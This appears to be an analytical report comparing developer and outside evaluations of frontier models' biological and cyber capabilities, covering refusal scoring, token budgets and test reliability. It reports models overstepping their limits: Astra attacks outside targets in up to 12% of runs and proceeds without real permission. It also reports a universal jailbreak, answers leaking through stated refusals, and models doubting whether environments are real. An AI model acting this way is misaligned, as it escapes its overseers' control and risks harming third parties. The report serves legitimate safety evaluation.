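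Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* cites a cybersecurity benchmark on which Mythos scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, and calls this solid incremental progress. The same scores mean that Mythos failed about half as often, so whether the progress looks incremental depends partly on whether one compares success rates or failure rates. Neither comparison shows how many more real attacks would succeed.

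Others questioned Anthropic's motives or its priorities. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the announcement "very much a PR play". An industry veteran interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, said the real problem was fixing flaws, not finding them. But a model that finds flaws faster will add to the backlog, so this objection is not reassuring. Marcus himself did not dismiss the danger, and argued in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that Mythos had made the case for regulation clearer.

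### Old models and untested experts

The main reply to the sceptics is that a bench trial takes so long that its models are out of date by the time the results appear. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (METR, 2026) reports that the Active Site trial required four people's full attention for over a year. Participants got GPT-5 only in the last two weeks or so, and the results came out six months after they finished. A developer that waited for such a trial before rating each model would usually be rating one it had already replaced, though METR's author thinks later trials could be quicker. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that METR gives for LAB-Bench.

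Newer models might have done better on the DNA assembly task. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks to see why that task had gone so badly (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which a model could in principle do on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which seemed to show that most had failed at the lab work itself.

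But many of those 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt. The success rate among people who had a chance was therefore 12 of 29, or 41%, compared with 12 of 56, or 21%, in the original count. The models had often given bad advice, but the researchers report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes.

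This weakens the claim that only a lack of practical skill held the novices back. It also fits the earlier finding that the models helped most with growing cells, a task people usually learn from a mentor. But it partly supports the sceptics, because models that had done well on biology exams still gave wrong answers when beginners asked for help. 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach also failed anyway. Only a new trial can show how many more would succeed with better advice.

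Experts may also gain where novices do not. Hong and colleagues suggest that a trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a more precise question, while a beginner may not realise the answer is wrong. Since experts write the exam questions in technical language, a high score may better predict a model's value to specialists than to novices. A null result among novices therefore provides little evidence about whether a model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 level or OpenAI's Critical level, which largely concern people who already have expertise or can hire it.

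Experts would be difficult to test because they differ greatly in skill and are hard to recruit. In the online discussion of *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, one participant suggested that random assignment could even out differences in skill in a trial with about 100 experts, perhaps recruited from large groups of doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

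## Do outside tests find more biological capability than developers report?

Outsiders can check whether developers report exam scores accurately, however well those scores predict performance in the lab. SecureBio and OpenAI both ran the same kind of virology exam on OpenAI's two most recent flagship models, and SecureBio's scores were about two percentage points lower. SecureBio has added more by measuring things OpenAI did not, such as how much information a model discloses while refusing a request and how well it designs proteins. Nearly all of this evidence concerns OpenAI's models. There is very little outside evidence on Anthropic's claim that its models fall short of CB-2.

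### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as isolating a virus, growing tissue or working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio chose methods with both harmful and legitimate uses, and left out openly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and a model must pick all the true ones and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because a question with four statements has 16 possible answers and one with ten has 1,024.

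This rule lowers people's scores too. A virologist who judges nine of a question's ten statements correctly gets no credit for that question, which helps explain why the 36 experts averaged only 22.1%, even with internet access and questions matched to their specialities. The rule also means that a model with twice the experts' score does not have twice their knowledge of virology. If a question has six statements and each judgement is independent, a score of 22.1% corresponds to judging about 78% of statements correctly, and a score of 44% to about 87%.

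In April 2025, SecureBio and its collaborators reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the experts it was compared with. OpenAI reported 59% using the easier single-answer format, so its higher score did not mean that it had found more ability.

Anthropic reports a similar improvement in Claude, which went within a year from scoring below world-class experts on the VCT to scoring comfortably above them. Matching scores from a developer and SecureBio are not independent evidence that the test measures danger, because both used questions SecureBio wrote.

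### What SecureBio found in GPT-5.5

By April 2026 SecureBio had three more sets of exam questions, and it ran all four sets on GPT-5.5. One covers basic methods of molecular biology. Another covers laboratory work on viruses that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. World-Class Bio, the hardest, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It requires written answers, which SecureBio marks against a list of points an answer must include and errors it must avoid.

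GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT, 56.2% on molecular biology, 64.7% on the high-concern viruses and 53.2% on World-Class Bio. It was the first OpenAI model to beat every expert who had taken the VCT, though Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so. It also beat every expert on the other three sets except one, who had answered only two of the World-Class Bio questions.

*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's effort to move from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. ABC-Bench, for instance, gives a model three tasks that require software tools, including writing the program for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three and outperformed the median expert, but it set no records and sometimes made simple mistakes, such as bad indentation in a script. On ABLE, a protein-design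 project divided into nine tasks, GPT-5.5 refused too often for SecureBio to draw firm conclusions.

Some of those refusals still contained part of the answer. On one ABLE task, the model stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks, because it offered an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. On the most sensitive ABC-Bench task, it refused 23% of attempts wholly or partly, but typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway. OpenAI's content filters, which were off in these tests, might have caught these answers in the public product. Even so, a developer that counts every stated refusal as safe would overestimate how well its safety training works.

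The biologists who questioned the model by hand found that it could propose a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study, and it correctly interpreted two of the study's figures. It also misread a published paper and defended the mistake until someone pointed it out. SecureBio thought the model would probably be of limited value to novices because it tended to give general direction but withhold practical detail. An experienced person might still use it to identify the hardest parts of a project or choose design software.

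### How refusals can reverse a ranking

A refusal-corrected score covers only the questions a model answered. GPT-5.4's refusal-corrected score on World-Class Bio was 57.2%, but it refused about 16% of the questions, so it got 48.0% of the whole test right. GPT-5.5 refused only 4.9%. The table compares the two models under three ways of treating refusals, assuming that GPT-5.5's score of 53.2% is also refusal-corrected.

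| Treatment of refused questions | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 57.2% | 53.2% | GPT-5.4 |
| Counted as wrong | 48.0% | 50.6% | GPT-5.5 |
| Counted as correct | 64.0% | 55.5% | GPT-5.4 |

SecureBio does not say clearly whether it excluded refusals from the 53.2% or counted them as wrong. If it counted them as wrong, GPT-5.5's three scores become 55.9%, 53.2% and 58.1%, and the order of the models stays the same in every row.

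Counting refusals as wrong shows how much help an ordinary user would get without trying to bypass the safeguards. Leaving them out estimates what the model knows, assuming it would have done equally well on the questions it refused. OpenAI counts them as correct to get an upper limit. A developer could make the same model look weaker or stronger by changing how refusals are scored, so a score without its refusal rate is hard to interpret.

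Scores that leave out refused questions become unreliable when a model refuses many of them. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the test of high-concern viruses, but its score counts only the questions it answered, and it refused more than 90% of the test. Those it answered may have been the easiest or the least dangerous. Testing a version without safeguards avoids most of this problem, although that version may differ from the ordinary model in other ways. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on predicting how mutations change a human protein, the version that does not refuse scored 0.35 and the ordinary one scored 0.40.

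SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index has risen across successive generations of models, even with refusals counted against them. The index combines several tests, using the method behind Epoch AI's index of general ability. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score lower on it than older ones from the same family because they refuse more.

### GPT-5.5's second score

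SecureBio later gave GPT-5.5 a higher score on World-Class Bio than the 53.2% from April. In its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol tests, SecureBio reports that Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI gives the exact figure as 59.7%. The 6.5-point increase is far outside the 0.6-point margin SecureBio gave for the April score. Neither SecureBio's summary nor OpenAI's system card explains the difference.

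Refusals cannot explain all of the difference in scores. If the April score counted refusals as wrong, leaving them out would raise it to 55.9%, and counting them all as correct would raise it only to 58.1%. The software around the model may also have contributed, but Sol scored about 68% on this test with and without OpenAI's Codex software, so the software seems unlikely to have made much difference.

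The most natural explanation is that SecureBio tested different versions of the model. In April it had an unfinished checkpoint, and OpenAI may have improved the model before release. If so, the pre-deployment result understated the released model's capability. SecureBio may also have changed the questions or the marking, in which case the April score is out of date.

Sol's apparent gain depends on which GPT-5.5 score is used. It is about 15 points over the April score but only nine over the later one. The later score also puts GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.4, whereas the April score put it behind. SecureBio now publishes its scores on a public dashboard and says it runs the tests in identical configurations, which should make comparisons between models more reliable. However, a pre-deployment report still covers only the version that the tester received.

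### GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its refusals

With the content filters off, SecureBio tested the version of Sol that OpenAI planned to launch and the "railfree" variant, which also lacks the trained refusals. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the launch version beat every model SecureBio had tested on three of its four exams. Its biggest gain over GPT-5.5 was on World-Class Bio.

The two versions differed most on SecureBio's test of whether a model could help someone get past the checks DNA suppliers run to stop people from buying dangerous sequences. The launch version refused the task outright, as did other leading models with their safeguards in place, while the railfree variant set a record. SecureBio added that the variant's approach was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice.

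A tester with only the launch version would have recorded no ability on this task, which is why SecureBio asks for versions that do not refuse. The result from the non-refusing version does not show that someone using the public product could get the same help, since they would first have to defeat the trained refusals and the filters. Results from both versions belong in a risk assessment, because an attacker might find a jailbreak or steal the model.

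SecureBio's biologists also judged that Sol gave experts "meaningful" uplift on tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses, though it still needed human input because of its weak judgement. According to OpenAI's account of the findings, those who might benefit included laboratory scientists with little computing experience. This does not contradict OpenAI's conclusion that Sol was below its Critical level. That level also concerns help for experts, but helping a biologist with unfamiliar software falls well short of enabling one to create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI says it considers external testing alongside its own Critical tests, but does not explain how much weight it gave SecureBio's finding.

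### How often models refuse dangerous requests

SecureBio tests models' safeguards as well as their abilities. After OpenAI released Sol to a limited group of customers, SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts and agreed on how models should respond. Of these, 249 request the most dangerous information, and models should refuse them no matter who asks. Another 149 concern research that could be misused, which models should discuss only with verified researchers. The other 144 are harmless, though some are borderline.

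Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. If "high-risk" means the 249 prompts that models should refuse for everyone, Sol failed to refuse about 85 of them. Exam scores would not reveal this weakness in the safeguards that OpenAI relies on when it releases a model rated High. The result does not show how useful Sol's answers were, because BioTIER records whether a model refuses and does not yet grade the quality of its answers.

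Among 52 models from ten major developers, the least cautious refused fewer than 10% of the prompts that the public should not get answers to, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Even the best open-weight model refused less than half. Most models answered nearly all the harmless questions, so strong refusals need not make a model much less useful. The harmless questions that cautious models refused were mostly those closest to dangerous subjects.

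A developer can also change its safeguards without releasing a new model. Over about three months, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rise by almost 30% after Google added a filter. Refusals fell for GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, and barely changed for Claude Opus 4.8. An outside report on safeguards can therefore become outdated within weeks, and the 66% for Sol applies only to the product as it was when SecureBio tested it.

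### GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to the summary in OpenAI's system card, Astra set a new VCT record of 57.8% and scored 57.7% on a second version of the test. On the high-concern viruses it was about level with Sol, but on World-Class Bio it scored 61.6%, compared with Sol's 67.6%. All these scores exclude refused questions. A new flagship can therefore be better at troubleshooting but worse at recalling rare knowledge, so looking at only one exam would give the wrong impression of the change.

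Astra improved more clearly on work with software tools. ReproBAIT gives a model a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and measures how much of the tool's published performance the model can reproduce. On the six tasks that SecureBio gave Astra, the version of Astra without refusals reached 83%, and the equivalent version of Sol reached 69%. The 85% that OpenAI reported for Sol in July was for a different set of tasks, so comparing the headline scores in the two models' system cards would wrongly suggest that Astra was slightly worse.

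Both versions of Astra also produced designable proteins, which have a realistic chance of folding as planned, within SecureBio's limits on time and computing. No model had done this before in SecureBio's tests. This matters for the Critical level because OpenAI's own tests for that level measure only prediction. Designing a protein that folds is still far from creating a dangerous pathogen.

On the DNA-order task, the version without refusals averaged 0.728, almost the same as Sol's 0.726. However, one response earned full marks, which SecureBio had never seen before. SecureBio's experts had concerns about that response's efficiency and reliability and could not say whether it would work in practice.

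### The results side by side

OpenAI and SecureBio treat refusals differently, so their scores for Astra aren't directly comparable. In its run of the virology exam, OpenAI reported 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with refusals counted as correct, which implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Dividing 55.8% by the 92.7% of questions it answered gives a score of about 60.2% on those questions, slightly above SecureBio's 57.8%.

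| Model | SecureBio's result | Developer's own result | Developer's verdict | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% on the VCT | 59% on a single-answer version | Just below High | Not comparable |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% on the VCT | Over 48% on correcting errors in unpublished protocols | High | Not comparable, though both scores were above the expert level |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.5% on the VCT | 55.5% on SecureBio's virology questions | High, below Critical | Roughly equal |
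| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8% on the VCT, refusals left out | About 60.2% on the same basis | High, below Critical | Roughly equal |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No pre-release biology test disclosed | Expert trials and automated tests | Below CB-2 | No outside result to compare |

SecureBio's scores for Sol and Astra are slightly lower than OpenAI's, so they give no sign that OpenAI reported less virology knowledge than an outsider could find. A two-point gap is six or seven questions, and small differences in settings could easily produce it. The question sets may also differ, since OpenAI lists 350 questions in its card for Sol but 322, the number in the VCT, in its card for Astra.

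This agreement does little to test OpenAI's danger ratings, because both scores were far above OpenAI's 31% cut-off. SecureBio's score could have been ten points higher or lower and still supported a High rating. The dispute is now over the Critical threshold, which the VCT cannot settle because a model can be excellent at troubleshooting known methods without being able to design a new pathogen. SecureBio's work on protein design and expert uplift is more relevant, but SecureBio has no agreed score for the Critical level either.

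Outsiders also have less to compare at other companies. SecureBio says access varies between developers and that companies often define the scope of testing themselves. It can run its exams on any public model, but a model may refuse too many questions to give a useful score. Outsiders are then likely to find less capability than the developer, which can test a version that does not refuse.

### Outside evidence on CB-2

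Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but Anthropic has disclosed no outside test of it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably does not reach the threshold. Its reviewers worked from what Anthropic had published, so they could find weak reasoning but not an ability that Anthropic had missed.

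The reviewers found that the verdict depended heavily on a few people. Anthropic relied mostly on experts, possibly fewer than ten, who judged the model's strategic advice, ideas and technical guidance. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Experts can notice failures that an automated test would miss, but with so few, one person's standards can have a large effect. Expert review also takes time, which may be hard to find as models arrive faster. The reviewers knew of no new automated CB-2 test since 28 May 2026.

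The reviewers also questioned the elicitation in an RNA modelling and design task. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it. It gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a suitable specialist's time at about $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that people had received two to ten times the model's resources. Those prices alone give a ratio of six to fifteen, though including the cost of the processor would reduce it. Models often do better on hard tasks with a larger token budget, so the score may understate what Mythos 5.1 can do. Anthropic could test this by rerunning the task at several token budgets, and publish the results.

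Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine other risks, including what the model might do autonomously. It could presumably have done the same for biology, with extra protection for sensitive material. Outside testers would need that cooperation to test for CB-2, because those are the abilities a public Claude model is most likely to refuse to show.

The reviewers suggest a less demanding alternative: letting an outside body see all the unpublished data behind the verdict and ask follow-up questions. They cite SecureBio's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports as a guide. Anthropic has included a chapter on novel chemical and biological weapons in a risk report, so such a review could address the same threat as CB-2. It would show whether the unpublished data support the verdict, but only new tests could show whether Anthropic had drawn out the model's full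 ability.

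## Do outside tests find more cyber capability than developers report?

In cybersecurity, outside testers have mostly confirmed the advances that developers announced, and OpenAI's own staff got further with GPT-6 Astra than outside testers did. The comparison is less exact than in biology, where SecureBio and OpenAI ran nearly the same virology exam. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular rely largely on private tests that differ from the developers' tests, so readers can usually compare only the two sides' conclusions, not their scores.

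### Single tasks and simulated networks

Capture-the-flag tasks, where a model breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden string (the flag), are easy to mark because the model either finds the string or doesn't. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty for the institute's 96 tasks, based on the experience a person would typically need. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks call for one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks for three to ten, and expert tasks for more than ten.

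Each task tests one skill, but an intruder in a company's network has to combine dozens of skills, and an early mistake can ruin the rest of the attack. AISI built its cyber ranges to test skills in combination. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. Its 32 steps start with exploring the network and end with taking it over entirely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

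AISI reports how often a model finishes a range and how many steps it completes on average. The average includes failed attempts, so it can show progress before any model finishes. However, AISI says the step count cannot show whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it lost track of a long plan.

### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview around the time of its announcement in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a multi-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

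Mythos failed to finish the Cooling Tower test because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment. The failure is therefore little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had directed it to and given it network access.

AISI's range tests movement through a network, so its result doesn't change the number of software flaws and Firefox attacks that Anthropic reported. But it supports Anthropic's broader claim that Mythos was a large advance in cyber ability.

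The security company XBOW tested something closer to Anthropic's claim. A team of ten experts measured how well Mythos found flaws. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it had access to the source code. XBOW agreed with Anthropic that the model was an improvement, calling it "a major advance", but found it only fair or mediocre on some tasks that required judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run. A GPT-5.5 agent given more time often did as well or better for less money.

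### What ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of AISI's ten attempts. This shows that it can finish the test, but gives only a rough estimate of how often it would. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 11% to 60%.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 83%. That range overlaps heavily with the earlier checkpoint's. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of three or more would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

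Cooling Tower gives better evidence of an improvement, because the newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and no earlier model, including the earlier version of Mythos, had finished it at all. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also gave its partners the newer checkpoint, so AISI's April report probably understated what the partners' model could do.

Sources disagree about how often GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which summarises AISI's first report on the model, gives 2 of 10 attempts. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's system card also uses 2. AISI's May post reports 3 of 10. Both numbers come from AISI reports published at different times, and the institute doesn't explain the change. It may have tested another version, since The Decoder labels a curve on AISI's May chart as GPT-5.5-Cyber,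 although AISI's text refers to GPT-5.5. AISI may also have rerun the test, in which case one extra success could easily be luck.

The difference between 2 and 3 completions for GPT-5.5 matters more when comparing it with Sol, which completed the range in 7 of 10 attempts. If the two models were equally capable, a gap at least as large as that between 2 and 7 would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and one at least as large as that between 3 and 7 about 18% of the time. Sol is probably better at this range, but the completions alone are weaker evidence than they first appear.

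More attempts would settle much of this. AISI says one full-length run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so 100 attempts would cost about $8,500 in model fees. A 30% success rate over 100 attempts would have a confidence interval of about 22% to 40%. Newer models can cost several times more, and staff must check the results, but a government institute could probably afford larger samples for the models that matter most.

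On AISI's expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch. These figures do not show which model is stronger. They would fit 105 attempts per model, for instance 21 tasks tried five times each, in which case GPT-5.5 succeeded on three more attempts than Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview score is lower than the 73% in AISI's April report, which suggests that AISI changed the tasks or ran them again.

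The clearest problem AISI found in GPT-5.5 was a universal jailbreak, which bypassed the safeguards and got prohibited help on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking the final version. The jailbreak shows how much of GPT-5.5's ability a malicious user could reach. It does not mean that the model was more capable than OpenAI thought.

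### Why the token budget changes the answer

AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. Its completion rate is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker using more tokens could achieve with it.

Testers used to have less reason to worry about token limits, because many models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that this had changed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

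In AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which is about 4.6 doublings at around five percentage points each. A developer that stopped testing at 2 million tokens could honestly report a model as weak when an attacker with more money would find it useful.

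In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* made the warning more general. It argues that a score is hard to interpret without knowing the token budget, and that testers should plot scores against budgets instead of giving a single number. Its best example is The Last Ones, a cyber range that no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that no model could finish it. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported the institute's concern that lower-budget tests could distort decisions about whether to release a model.

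A low token limit reduces measured capability most on long tasks, which most resemble a real intrusion. AISI estimates that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed limit that is ample for short tasks therefore stops the agent before it can finish long ones.

Ordinary criminals, as well as governments, can afford these budgets. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average attempt cost about $10, and every attempt cost less than $60. Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, since an attacker has to pay for the failures too. Ten attempts at $10 each with two successes would cost $50 per success, which is very little if the target holds anything valuable.

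The same reasoning may not apply to biology. Extra tokens help most when a model can test its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it fails. AISI found no benefit from very large token budgets on a set of health questions, where every model's scores levelled off within its usual limit. Even in software engineering, METR's results suggest that extra tokens do not help with some tasks.

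### How quickly cyber ability has grown

Like METR, AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, but here it uses the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time rather than 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it could not tell whether their results marked the start of a faster trend or were a single jump.

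The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's data on software engineering give a similar 4.2 months. But the estimates for the newest models are much less certain. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the smaller budget, so AISI could not tell from these tests where it would begin to fail. AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

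The token budget affects the trend as well as the scores. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated task length from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which means task length doubled in about five-eighths of the time. AISI's small budget made its results easier to compare over the years but made progress look slower.

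OpenAI's tests have also become too easy. The company retired its internal capture-the-flag tasks and another benchmark that it had used to decide whether to rate a model High in cybersecurity, because models were scoring near the maximum. Developers and outsiders both need harder tests, so an outside test is not automatically more sensitive than a developer's.

AISI's results also bear on Gary Marcus's argument that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did. In July 2026, AISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be the most capable open-weight model it had tested for cyber. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the capture-the-flag tasks. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and matched only the older Opus 4.5. These results do not support the view that Mythos added little. AISI put the lead of closed models at four to seven months, down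 from six to ten for most of 2025, which suggests that the lead can be short.

### GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's tests

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on three sets of challenges. The most realistic, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
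|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks, network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular predicted the difficulty levels, and its predictions were not very accurate. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite result is also weak evidence of a limit, because that level had only seven challenges. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would fail all seven about 6% of the time.

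Sol's total of 15% of the challenges is also surprising, because it was about 10% (19 of 197) in July. The set of challenges had changed, and Irregular may also have tested Sol differently. Sol's newer score is the better comparison for Astra because Irregular measured both on the same version of the test. Using the older score would make the improvement look larger than it was.

Irregular estimated that each success with Astra cost roughly a third as much as one with Sol, assuming the same price per token. It concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one case, Astra broke into part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it.

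### OpenAI's own results for Astra

OpenAI also found that Astra was a large advance over Sol. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 new challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to contain AI agents, while Sol succeeded on one. On a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the problems within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. Astra also used about a quarter as many tokens as Sol on this test.

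The 100% score that OpenAI reported for Astra on ExploitBench probably overstates the model's ability. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, and Astra may have learned about some of those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI had given it, then recalled another known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

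OpenAI and Irregular differ most on hardened targets. OpenAI rated Astra Critical because of its attacks on browsers and operating systems. For those attacks, OpenAI ran the model at its highest effort level, with web access, the targets' source code and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the problem). Irregular tested Astra without internet access and did not report a token budget or time limit.

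OpenAI may have tried harder, in which case both results are accurate for the effort put into them. The targets also differed, and Astra may be able to find flaws in some hardened systems but not in others. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold the product names, since users may not yet have installed fixes, but outsiders therefore have to take the most important result largely on trust.

| Model | Developer's finding | Outside finding | Did outsiders find more? |
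|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Thousands of flaws and 181 usable Firefox attacks | AISI: finished The Last Ones in 3, later 6, of 10 attempts. XBOW: a major advance in finding flaws | About the same, using different tests |
| GPT-5.5 | No comparable score | AISI: finished The Last Ones in 2 or 3 of 10 attempts | Unclear for capability, though AISI found a universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No complete attack on a well-defended target by itself | AISI: finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, but never a range with anti-virus software | About the same |
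| GPT-6 Astra | Successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Irregular: 86 of 226 challenges, but no fully hardened target | Less |

The AI Security Institute's published work on Astra does not settle the difference between OpenAI and Irregular. By late October 2026, the institute's list of posts included no result for Astra on The Last Ones. It had published a test of how Astra behaves when it has a chance to attack something it shouldn't.

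### What Astra can do and what it is allowed to do

A capability test measures whether a model can carry out an attack that the tester has asked for. AISI's test of Astra instead measured how often the model attacked something outside its assignment. That rate doesn't directly measure skill, because a weak model might constantly try to exceed its limits and a very capable one might never do so.

AISI gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the network's responses to Astra's actions, so no real system was at risk. When the instructions did not say whether Astra could use the internet, it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). These rates describe the same model under different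 instructions, so neither is its overall rate.

AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, while OpenAI claims that Astra stays within its authorised limits better than Sol. These findings can both be right, because OpenAI tested the models on ordinary work and AISI built a situation to tempt the model. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol on 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding work, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra may behave better than Sol most of the time but worse under pressure to solve a hard security problem. AISI's 12% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that Astra will attack an outsider during normal use.

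OpenAI also reports that in this test Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time, but in 27% of cases went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The 27% must refer either to a subset of the runs or to a broader set of actions than attacks on outside targets, since the highest overall rate of those attacks was 12%.

Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it knew that nothing was real. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their limits. AISI was running further experiments to see how much believing the environment was simulated affected Astra's actions.

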